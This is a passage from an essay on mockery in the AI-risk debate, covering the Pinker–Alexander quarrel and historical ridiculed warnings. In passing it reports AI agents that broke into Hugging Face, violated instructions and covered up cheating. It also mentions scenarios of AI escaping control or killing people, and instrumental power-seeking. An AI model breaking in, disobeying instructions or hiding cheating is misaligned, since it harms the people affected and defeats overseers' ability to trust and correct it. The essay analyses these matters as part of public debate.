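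Public concern did not fall during the September campaign. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and she thinks hostility to AI grew after the administration began its attacks. The pollster David Shor, quoted in thezvi, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Like the earlier polls, these can't isolate the effect of ridicule, because Coxon's warning was widely covered at the time. Effective altruists also stayed in public view. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the movement was "on an up" and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York.

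Claims about the advocates' own influence need the same caution. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* credits warnings about superintelligence with shaping rules in several countries. The evidence is best for Britain, because the government there set up a body whose mandate centres on extreme risks, the subject of the warnings. However, ministers had also seen ChatGPT, which may have influenced their decision.

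Researchers could measure how ridicule affects laws by comparing legislators whom a campaign mocked with similar legislators it did not, and seeing who later dropped a bill or changed a vote. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. By the end of September, the White House had obtained a voluntary safety commitment from the leading AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright told Shapira he doubted that either step would amount to much. He said Trump was "trying to avoid getting run over by the doom train".

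## Mockery in both directions, and what serious engagement changes

AI-risk advocates also have insults for people who disagree with them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence permanently, has written about "AI risk deniers" since 2015. The phrase likens sceptics to people who deny climate change, a comparison he makes openly.

### Deniers

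In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) adapts his definition of AI risk denial from writing about climate denial. Deniers reject what he takes to be a scientific consensus about the danger, or doubt it without good reason. He argues that climate denial caused dangerous delays and that AI risk denial could do the same, so people should call it out, as they do with denial in history and medicine. He limits the term to rejecting the risks of AI systems that already exist, and calls doubt about superintelligence scepticism because nobody can yet test such a machine.

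The problem with Yampolskiy's argument is its appeal to consensus. His evidence includes open letters with thousands of signatures, but he describes the consensus as agreement that AI needs to be made safe and beneficial, which many sceptics also want. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction vary enormously. He also discounts the opinions of outsiders and of AI researchers who don't specialise in safety, whom he compares to cement experts with opinions about emergency exits. The remaining experts mostly chose their field because they were worried, so their agreement is weak evidence.

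Yampolskiy had some provocation. He lists dozens of insults that critics have used against AI-risk advocates, including "luddite", "paranoid" and "AI weenies". He insists that sceptics are "very smart, ethical human beings", but he also jokes that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to discuss AI safety. Critics make a similar joke, that advocates got their fears from the film.

He then explains why sceptics believe what they do. Their salaries and shares may depend on AI, and a machine cleverer than people might threaten their self-esteem, a suggestion he takes from Seth Baum. Andrew Ng does the same to the other side in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025). His explanations for why some knowledgeable people warn of extinction include companies wanting regulation to burden their competitors and entrepreneurs using fear to attract investors. Each may be right about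 some people, but both explanations assume that the other side is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

Advocates also have a history of quarrels with people who work on AI's present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes on both sides. Some advocates have dismissed work on bias as politically one-sided "pet issues", or worried that it is like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Their opponents have called fear of extinction a fetish and language models "spicy autocorrect". Yet Bristow and colleagues find that the two groups support many of the same policies and both think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously.

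Moral stigma would be much harsher than any of these labels. In 2023 an argument circulated among effective altruists that public disgust could slow AI more than regulation. If people came to regard AI researchers the way they regard arms dealers, talented researchers would leave for other jobs, and investors and suppliers would withdraw. Governments would then find it easier to agree on limits, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. This was a forecast rather than a recommendation.

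Anyone who adopted it as a plan would have to treat many people as evil, including some who build AI systems in the hope of making them safer. The plan could also backfire, because the researchers most sensitive to shame would leave first, leaving those least troubled by what other people think of the risks they take. Advocates can criticise a developer's conduct without any of this. Jacob Coxon's charge that AI companies are gambling with people's lives is a moral accusation, but a company could answer it by showing that the risk is small.

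### A parody with an argument in it

Advocates' best-known joke about sceptics is probably *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a mock-academic paper that Garfinkel and colleagues published in 2017. It argues that machines will never be larger than humans. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised its reasoning in an October 2026 letter to Steven Pinker. In his retelling, size isn't a single quantity, since a snake may be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall. Everything is big in some ways and small in others, so it is unsophisticated to speculate about machines that are "bigger" than us.

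The target is an argument that some sceptics make about intelligence:

1. Intelligence consists of many different abilities.
2. A system can be good at some of them and bad at others.
3. Therefore no machine can be more intelligent than a human being.

If we replace "intelligence" with "size" and "abilities" with "dimensions", both premises are still true, but the conclusion is false because a cruise ship is bigger than a person. So the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises in either case.

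A sceptic can reply that a cruise ship is bigger than a person in every dimension, length, width and height, and in weight, so nobody has to decide which of these matters most. A machine would be more intelligent than us in the same uncontroversial way only if it overtook us at every ability that matters. The sceptic can therefore name an ability and explain why machines will continue to lack it. The parody also refutes only the claim that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless. It gives no reason to expect such a machine soon or to think it would be dangerous.

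That makes the parody both ridicule and criticism. Without the jokes, it would still contain a counterexample, whereas calling a sceptic a "denier" gives him nothing to answer except the insult.

Sceptics also write mockery that contains an argument. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, from November 2026, is more serious than its title suggests. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, want people to examine the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise probabilities. They see little evidence that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted "of their own volition", but they accept that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. An advocate could reply that whether people could have stopped the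 agents matters more than whether to call their behaviour volition.

### Names and identities

Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can lower her estimate to 5 per cent when she learns something new. If her friends and opponents all know her as a doomer, the same change may look like desertion, and she may have to join people who have laughed at her. The essayist Paul Graham has written that people can never have a fruitful argument about something that is part of their identity. Opponents of the word "doomer" think it turns an opinion into an identity. Once some people are doomers, others become non-doomers, and both groups start to judge a claim by who makes it.

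They prefer longer descriptions, such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about". They see the inconvenience of a longer phrase as an advantage because it encourages people to discuss arguments instead of one another. They also think it's hostile to give people a name that most of them haven't chosen.

Research on political conflict gives this some support. Bristow and colleagues report that political scientists regard *ideological sorting*, the division of people into groups with opposed opinions on everything, as a risk factor for destructive conflict. When people are less sorted, each group has more "surprising validators", members whose unexpected agreement with the other side helps the groups understand each other. A machine-learning researcher who fears extinction from AI and also campaigns against biased hiring software could be one, but colleagues who know her only as a doomer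 may never hear about her campaign.

The usual objection is that changing the word would make little difference. Social media rewards people for writing to their own followers, so rival groups would form whatever they called each other. Critics also need some name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year, and the alternatives have problems. "AI pessimist" would include Emily Bender, who has a low opinion of both AI and talk of doom. "AI optimist" could mean someone who expects a treaty to prevent superintelligence, or someone who expects machines to replace humanity and welcomes it. Yudkowsky suggested "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people have adopted. Any name that caught on would probably attract the same contempt, because people feel contempt for the view itself.

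The objection is convincing about the quarrel as a whole, but individual writers still have a reason to avoid "doomer", which leaves readers to guess between at least three views. A journalist can write "researchers who want a pause" instead, so that readers know what the researchers want.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker had been arguing with AI-risk advocates for years before he and Alexander fell out in 2026. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he was sceptical about AI doomsday scenarios. The forum post *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes Phil Torres, who accused Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men". In the 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution reproduced, Pinker wrote that parts of rationalism and effective altruism had "jumped the shark" by turning from malaria to supercomputers full of uploaded minds.

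Some advocates were more disappointed in Pinker than angry at him. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum thread about an earlier debate, includes comments from people who loved his books but were sad that he seemed not to know the field's basic concepts, such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal.

In September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social-media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate for money. Shapira lists the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Podcasters and debating societies then sent Alexander many offers to host the debate.

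Pinker declined in an open letter in *Quillette* on 26 September, calling such debates a "spectator sport" and a poor way to seek the truth. By Alexander's account, he apologised for any unintended offence, denied making personal attacks and set out four arguments. In one, he complained that advocates treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

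According to a Chinese summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker also objects that scenarios such as the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly, though he found it ironic that many people driving this race came from the community that had warned about it. He does take seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and his remedy is careful engineering with independent oversight and human control.

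Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it back to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He joked that he would have preferred a duel but California law forbade it.

His answer to the argument about intelligence was more careful. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He added that abilities tend to rise together, both in animals and in AI systems. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, by his account, a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. Today's systems are still worse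 than people at some things, but he expects further improvement to remove these weaknesses eventually.

The study is good evidence that a model better at one thing will usually be better at others, but it can't show how far models will improve. Alexander accepts that progress will level off one day, but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just below human ability. That is a reasonable challenge to a sceptic who is confident that it will.

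Alexander also accused Pinker of having doubted since 2019 that AI would become much more capable than it already was. One of Alexander's examples doesn't quite support this, because Pinker's doubt in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially" leaves room for a lot of improvement. But Pinker had already admitted to underestimating language models, so Alexander was largely right about Pinker's record.

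Pinker (2026) responded at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and headed his first section "Really? Really?" He opened with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker noted that Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance of Marco Rubio becoming the next Republican presidential nominee. He added that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away.

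The last remark is funny but misleading, because the passage Pinker quotes sets the killings in mid-2030, not within weeks. The comparison with Rubio is fairer, because it makes readers notice how large Alexander's probability is, and someone who publishes such a number should be able to defend it.

The exchange was rude, but it helps separate two questions. The first is whether AI will come to exceed people at nearly everything. Pinker and Alexander disagree about this, and Pinker admits he has lost some ground. The second is whether a very capable system would try to take control, which Pinker also disputes. He is right that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, but advocates base their fear on instrumental convergence instead, and Alexander's comparison of GPT-6 with GPT-3 has little bearing on that argument. Experiments on what AI agents do when people get in the way of their goals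 would be more useful to both men.

Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their language suggests. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, according to IT之家. Pinker could accept the research without accepting the agreement.

### What respectful engagement achieves

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. Koçak and colleagues describe one on AI risk in which small groups of opposing experts spent months in structured discussion. Their views converged very little, but the project produced a better account of the dispute, which was less about morality than about cause and effect, what will happen, and how to think about intelligence and control.

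The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern of disagreement without bringing opponents together. The researchers used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each pairing an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one. In 82 per cent of the pairs, one person could not consistently have held both conclusions, compared with 37 per cent for arguments about jobs and 26 per cent for arguments about human relationships. The guests made these arguments in long interviews, with time to explain themselves, so the contradictions were not just a product of short, hostile posts.

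About three-quarters of the conclusions in the study depended on at least one premise the speaker left unstated. Speakers most often left out their values and definitions, perhaps because they thought these too obvious to mention. A patient questioner can ask about a missing premise, which someone who answers with a joke usually doesn't do. Even so, Koçak and colleagues expect this kind of analysis to help observers and policymakers more than the people arguing.

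An invented example shows why two reasonable people can learn from the same evidence and still disagree. A sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, and an advocate puts it at 20 per cent. They agree to watch whether an AI system escapes human control and survives on its own before 2030. The sceptic thinks this has a 10 per cent chance, and the advocate thinks 60 per cent.

| | Sceptic's estimate of catastrophe | Advocate's estimate | Gap |
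|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| If a system escapes | 6% | 26% | 20 points |
| If no system escapes | 0.4% | 11% | about 11 points |

Both are consistent, because each person's present estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. For the advocate, 0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 11 = 20. If a system escapes, both will be more worried but slightly further apart. If none does, the gap between them will shrink by almost half. Being polite to each other would not change these figures.

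Advocates often hope that sceptics will agree with them once they know the arguments. Yampolskiy lists ignorance of the literature as one cause of scepticism, and David Krueger has said much the same about his colleagues. AI Impacts' surveys offer only modest support for this hope, since the researchers who had thought hard about the subject were at most slightly more worried than the rest.

Conversation changes some minds. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, says that talking to Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson shifted his views "quite a bit". Both are prominent sceptics whom he already knew, and he might have moved in the other direction if he had been friends with two advocates. Respect can also make people willing to listen. In *Existential risk I don't get it*, Ng compared fear of AI to old panics about elevators and novels, but felt "an ethical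 responsibility to keep an open mind", especially because he respected some of the people who were worried. His later letter on the psychology of doom suggests that he remained unconvinced.

### Whether ridicule causes the disagreement

The adversarial collaboration suggests that ridicule is not the main cause of the disagreement, because months of serious discussion did not bring the experts much closer together. This evidence is not conclusive. The participants had already formed their opinions, some may have done so partly in response to ridicule, and a few months of courteous discussion might not undo its effect.

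A more plausible explanation is that the disagreement comes first. Bristow and colleagues argue that people's beliefs about how likely uncontrollable AI is affect how far they trust others to be arguing in good faith. Each side can then find something to mock in the other. Someone who thinks the danger negligible will find it strange that an intelligent colleague wants a worldwide halt to AI development, and may conclude that she is vain, gullible or after money. She may find it just as strange that he ignores a danger she thinks is enormous, and conclude that he is in denial.

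Among people who know the arguments, ridicule seems mostly to accompany disagreement rather than cause it, though it may make them less willing to admit a mistake. It could have more influence on people who have not yet looked into the question, since they may decide whether to look into it based on their opinion of the people who already have.

People can be contemptuous of AI-risk advocates and still move closer to their view. The economist Noah Smith debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in December 2025. He later returned to the show, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, to explain why his p(doom) had risen, by a factor of ten according to Shapira. In the same interview, he called Shapira and Yudkowsky's record of getting governments to act "pathetic". The debate may not have caused the rise in his p(doom), since the episode's outline mentions agentic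 AI as a contributing factor.

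## What happened to other warnings that were laughed at

People on both sides of the dispute over AI argue from precedent. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that the physicist's colleagues doubted the idea behind the atomic bomb. The two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal say environmental warnings taught them that new risks usually resemble old ones. Both sides can find supporting cases because people have laughed at true and false warnings alike.

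### Asteroids

In 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson described the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the Earth. Few people took notice for forty years. Clark Chapman, one of the astronomers involved, describes how that changed in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998).

The first big change came in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported a layer of iridium in rock from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, and they concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction. Geologists later recognised the crater in Mexico. By then astronomers could also use craters on the Moon and the asteroids they had found near the Earth to estimate how often impacts happen. Chapman estimates that an object over a kilometre wide, which could do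 serious regional or even global damage, hits about once every 100,000 years.

Some scientists who accepted that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs were still wary of discussing future impacts. In 1988 Chapman and his colleague David Morrison offered a conference on mass extinctions a paper about the current danger from asteroids. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the past, but they eventually allowed a poster.

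Public mockery followed as the subject reached politicians. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids, columnists and humorists made fun of him. Astronomers called this the "giggle factor". But some of the suspicion was justified. At a 1992 workshop, the physicist Edward Teller and other veterans of America's missile-defence programme proposed using weapons against asteroids, and Teller's colleague Lowell Wood warned of small objects that in fact burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The *Wall Street Journal* headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" mocked people who needed a new enemy after the Cold War. Astronomers at the workshop, including Chapman, also objected to Wood's analysis.

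Congress asked NASA in 1990 to study how to find dangerous asteroids. Morrison's committee proposed six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. NASA did very little, and Chapman blames this "at least partly" on the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. But he also reports that the responsible NASA official preferred basic research and thought the search would compete with it.

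In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left black marks the size of the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Newsweek's *Planning Planetary Defense Against Asteroids* (2014) credits the collision with alarming Congress into funding a search. In Chapman's account, the funding took longer. Congress asked for a new plan before the last fragment had struck, but the plan was nearly a year late because the committee's chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work. NASA sent it to Congress in 1995 but advised against starting the survey because money was short.

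A false alarm revived interest. In March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, and withdrew the claim a day later. Congress held hearings that May, shortly before two films about impacts came out, and NASA promised to do more, aiming to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. The episode is a counterexample to Gary Marcus's reasonable worry that false alarms make people stop listening, although Chapman thought it had also damaged public confidence in astronomers.

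In 2000, American astronomers told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, that they still had trouble with the giggling, and the paper reported that NASA had spent only $2 million a year on the search. Yet two years later Morrison told Congress that astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids, which he said he could not have predicted a decade earlier (SpaceRef, 2002).

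Ridicule probably contributed to the delay, but nobody can say by how much, because a tight budget, an overworked chairman and the quarrel over weapons also contributed. Even if ridicule caused the whole eight-year delay between Congress's first request and NASA's promise, the chance of a large asteroid hitting in that time was only about 1 in 12,500. The warning is right even though no such asteroid has hit us, because it was a claim about odds. Astronomers could check those odds by counting craters and asteroids, but AI-risk advocates have nothing similar to count.

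### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power from splitting atoms were talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing a London street when he thought of a way to do it. If some element gave off two neutrons when hit by one, those two could split more atoms, and the reaction would keep growing. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction nine years later.

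Rutherford was dismissing people's *hopes* of releasing atomic energy, rather than a warning, in this popular story about experts who laugh too soon, according to the wire report in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). *Nature* even called his remark a "timely word of warning". He was deflating hype, as some critics of AI companies try to do now. Backreaction (2011), a physicist's blog, argues that he was perfectly reasonable in context, because he was talking about splitting atoms with a beam of protons, which uses far more energy than it releases. But he went beyond his evidence when he added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a useful scale.

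Szilard saw a danger because he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs the year before. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, so the public had no chance to laugh at his idea.

Other physicists heard Szilard's idea and were unimpressed. Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck in England with "such fantastic ideas". The historian Alex Wellerstein defends these physicists on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Szilard did not know of any element that would behave as he needed. One reaction in his patent absorbed energy instead of releasing it, and others relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks it was fair to treat Szilard as something of a crank until German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Physicists then quickly found that a splitting atom gives off spare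 neutrons, and Szilard was ready because he had spent five years thinking about what would follow.

Early in 1939 Fermi answered "Nuts!" to the suggestion that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. When fellow physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. AI-risk advocates like this exchange, and Rabi's point is sound. But physicists had just discovered fission and could test within weeks whether Fermi's doubts were justified, whereas people estimating the chance of extinction from AI have no comparable test.

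Winning over a respected scientist also helped. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted, and it reached officials who would not have read one from Szilard.

Scepticism may have delayed the discovery of uranium fission by several years. Szilard had wanted £2,000 to test all 92 known elements, and with that money somebody might have noticed fission sooner. Nazi Germany would then also have had those extra years, so it is hard to regret that physicists were slow to believe him.

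### Famine

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed at most a few million people, and the world's death rate fell. New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests in Asia, and India, which Ehrlich had thought beyond saving, became self-sufficient in grain.

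A possible defense of Ehrlich, that his warning helped prevent the disaster, doesn't fit the dates or his prediction. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been working on the new wheat since the 1940s, and Ehrlich had said it was already too late for such efforts to prevent mass starvation.

Ehrlich is a poor example of a ridiculed prophet, because most people didn't laugh at him at first. His book sold millions of copies, and he was a popular guest on Johnny Carson's television show. Mockery became common only after the decade had passed without the famine he had predicted, and after he lost a well-known bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon let him and two colleagues choose five metals, and bet them that the metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. All five were. The harvests are much better evidence against Ehrlich than the bet, because metal prices are weak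 evidence about starvation and he might have won in another decade.

Ridicule can't have delayed action in this case, and more doubt at the start might have done some good. Fear of overpopulation was one reason India's government sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich did not invent that fear, which many officials and charities already shared, but what governments did because of it shows that a false alarm can do harm.

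### Self-replicating machines

Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to bring enormous wealth but warned that they could threaten all life on Earth. By 2000 the fear had spread to magazines and novels, usually in the form of swarms of tiny robots that consume everything.

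Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. Rudy Baum introduced four letters between Smalley and Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (December 2003). The letters show how an argument can alternate between criticism and contempt.

Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, had no such fingers. Smalley made a good point in reply. He said that enzymes work in water, where chemistry can't make steel or a crystal of silicon, and asked what Drexler's machines would use instead. Drexler said that they would mechanically hold reacting molecules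 in the right position, inside something more like a factory. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had never seen a convincing case that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

At the end Smalley changed the subject from chemistry to the fears of schoolchildren. He had read 30 essays by students near Houston. Nearly half of the students assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the 30 were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. He may have been right about that, but the children's fear had no bearing on the chemistry, and adults sometimes have good reason to say frightening things.

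Baum notes that Smalley also thought talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology, his own field. Drexler replied that his warnings were an argument for *more* research, so that democracies would develop the technology first. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, he later complained that Smalley offered colourful metaphors and no relevant scientific argument. That complaint is unfair to Smalley's points about water and unwanted reactions. The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler, saying that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against him. But the burden was on Drexler to show that his machines would work, and more than twenty years later nobody has built one.

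Contempt for Drexler's ideas seems to have affected the American nanotechnology act of 2003. It originally called for a study of his molecular manufacturing, but legislators changed the subject to "molecular self-assembly". *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes an industry spokesman's explanation that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The spokesman was hardly neutral, and the change may have made little difference, because the committee that carried out the study considered Drexler's ideas anyway. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet predict reliably what the machines he proposed would be able to do.

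That leaves the warning unproven rather than refuted. In the 2003 letters, Drexler himself had dropped the part that frightened people most. He wrote that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", although they could still build more factories. No experiment settled the matter, and most people stopped worrying as the years passed and no assemblers appeared.

### The year-2000 bug

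Many old computer programs stored a year as two digits, so in 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. Programmers began warning about this long before 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Some people stocked up on food, and others laughed at them. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and the episode became a joke.

We should expect a quiet New Year whether the programmers had fixed a serious problem or the problem had never been serious. If the chance of a quiet New Year was, say, 90 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, then seeing one should hardly change anyone's mind about which was true.

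The year 2000 bug was real. Managers did not have to trust a forecast, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. A few faults also got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave about 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late and spent much less than the United States, also had few serious failures. They may have benefited from software that American firms had already repaired, and Russia depended less on computers. Still, countries that were so badly prepared should have suffered more if the most frightening predictions had been right.

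Both sides can therefore claim to have been partly right. The fault needed fixing, but it probably wouldn't have caused a general collapse, and some of the money was probably wasted. The jokes don't seem to have delayed the repairs much, since companies could test their own systems whatever people said.

### Counting false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies, on asbestos and overfishing among other things, in which people had ignored early warnings that proved correct. The editors also looked for cases of needless precaution and found none strong enough, though the agency considered the year-2000 bug a possible example for later study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

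Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second collection, tried to fill the gap. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They then checked each case against reviews by scientific bodies. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the supposed risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not real.

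| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

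Hansen and Tickner judged four of 88 cases, less than 5 per cent, to be false alarms, and they conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". The true share of false warnings may be higher, because the largest group of cases is still unsettled. Of the 32 cases they judged either real or false, one in eight was false.

Their definition also leaves out some of the clearest false alarms. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong and led many parents to refuse the vaccine, but health agencies kept recommending it, so the table lists it as an alarm without regulation. This definition suits a study of whether regulators overreact, but not a study of how often warnings are wrong, because it never counts a warning that officials rightly ignored as a false alarm.

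The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputed the verdicts in the first version of the count. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he objected that it labelled "many highly uncertain risks as 'real'". The "real" cases include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check it.

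The list is a poor guide to AI mainly because critics of regulation chose its cases to show that governments worry too much. It therefore leaves out warnings that everyone now accepts and obscure ones that never led to a dispute. Nearly all the cases also concern substances or products that already existed, such as pesticides, food additives and medicines, and scientists could test many of these on animals or compare exposed people with unexposed people. A warning about a machine that nobody has built is a different kind of claim, and the count doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

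The swine flu warning comes closest, because it was a forecast. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and three popular theories about flu cycles suggested that a new epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before the government stopped the programme, after reports linked it to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

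Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew then. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Judging by its minutes, the committee never properly discussed the idea, although the director and a few members reportedly talked it over during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. A proper debate about storing the vaccine might have helped in a way that mocking the people who feared an epidemic would not.

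### Survivorship bias

We remember Szilard because physicists later proved him right. Other people in the 1930s surely had grand ideas about atomic energy that came to nothing, but few of them are remembered. Drawing conclusions only from the cases we remember is called *survivorship bias*.

Selective memory can make mocked warnings seem far more reliable than they were. Suppose that people laughed at 1,000 warnings over a century and 50 of them were correct. If we remember 40 of the correct warnings but only 19 of the 950 mistaken ones, about two-thirds of the mocked warnings we can name will have been right. Someone who reasons from these famous examples will think that ridicule is a sign that a warning is correct, even though 95 per cent of all the mocked warnings were wrong.

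Lists of failed predictions have the opposite bias. A writer who collects prophecies of doom to mock them will include Ehrlich and leave out the astronomers. The agency's first collection was also one-sided, because every warning in it had proved justified. So we can't learn much about the next warning by counting how many famous ones were right or wrong.

To make a fair estimate, researchers would have to start with warnings whose outcome nobody knew at the time, such as every catastrophe predicted in one newspaper in one year, then record which ones people mocked and what happened. The hardest part would be scoring a warning like the one about asteroids, where the disaster has not happened but it was still sensible to look.

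## Whether dismissive framing is itself a hazard

Some AI-risk advocates think mockery is unfair and also makes a catastrophe more likely, because people who laugh at a danger rarely examine it. Others reply that false alarms also do harm, and that laughing at them is an easy way to limit that harm.

### Discourse impairment

Critch and Krueger (2020) stated the first claim most clearly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, three years before Krueger responded to the laughter at the White House. They divided the ways AI could cause human extinction into two tiers. The first contains events that would directly cause extinction, such as developers releasing a system without realising that humanity could not stop it. The second contains "hazardous social conditions" that make those events more likely. These include unsafe races between developers and *discourse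 impairment*, in which people and institutions fail to assess and address existential risk from AI because they have trouble communicating about it.

They list four ways it could happen:

- **Alarmism.** People raise too many concerns that turn out to be unreasonable, and others stop listening.
- **Politicisation.** Opinions about the risk become tied to political ideologies, as opinions about climate change have.
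- **Secrecy.** Researchers come to see information about the risk as too dangerous to share, so they work together less.
- **Science fiction.** Planning for safety reminds people of exciting stories, and they take it less seriously than they should.

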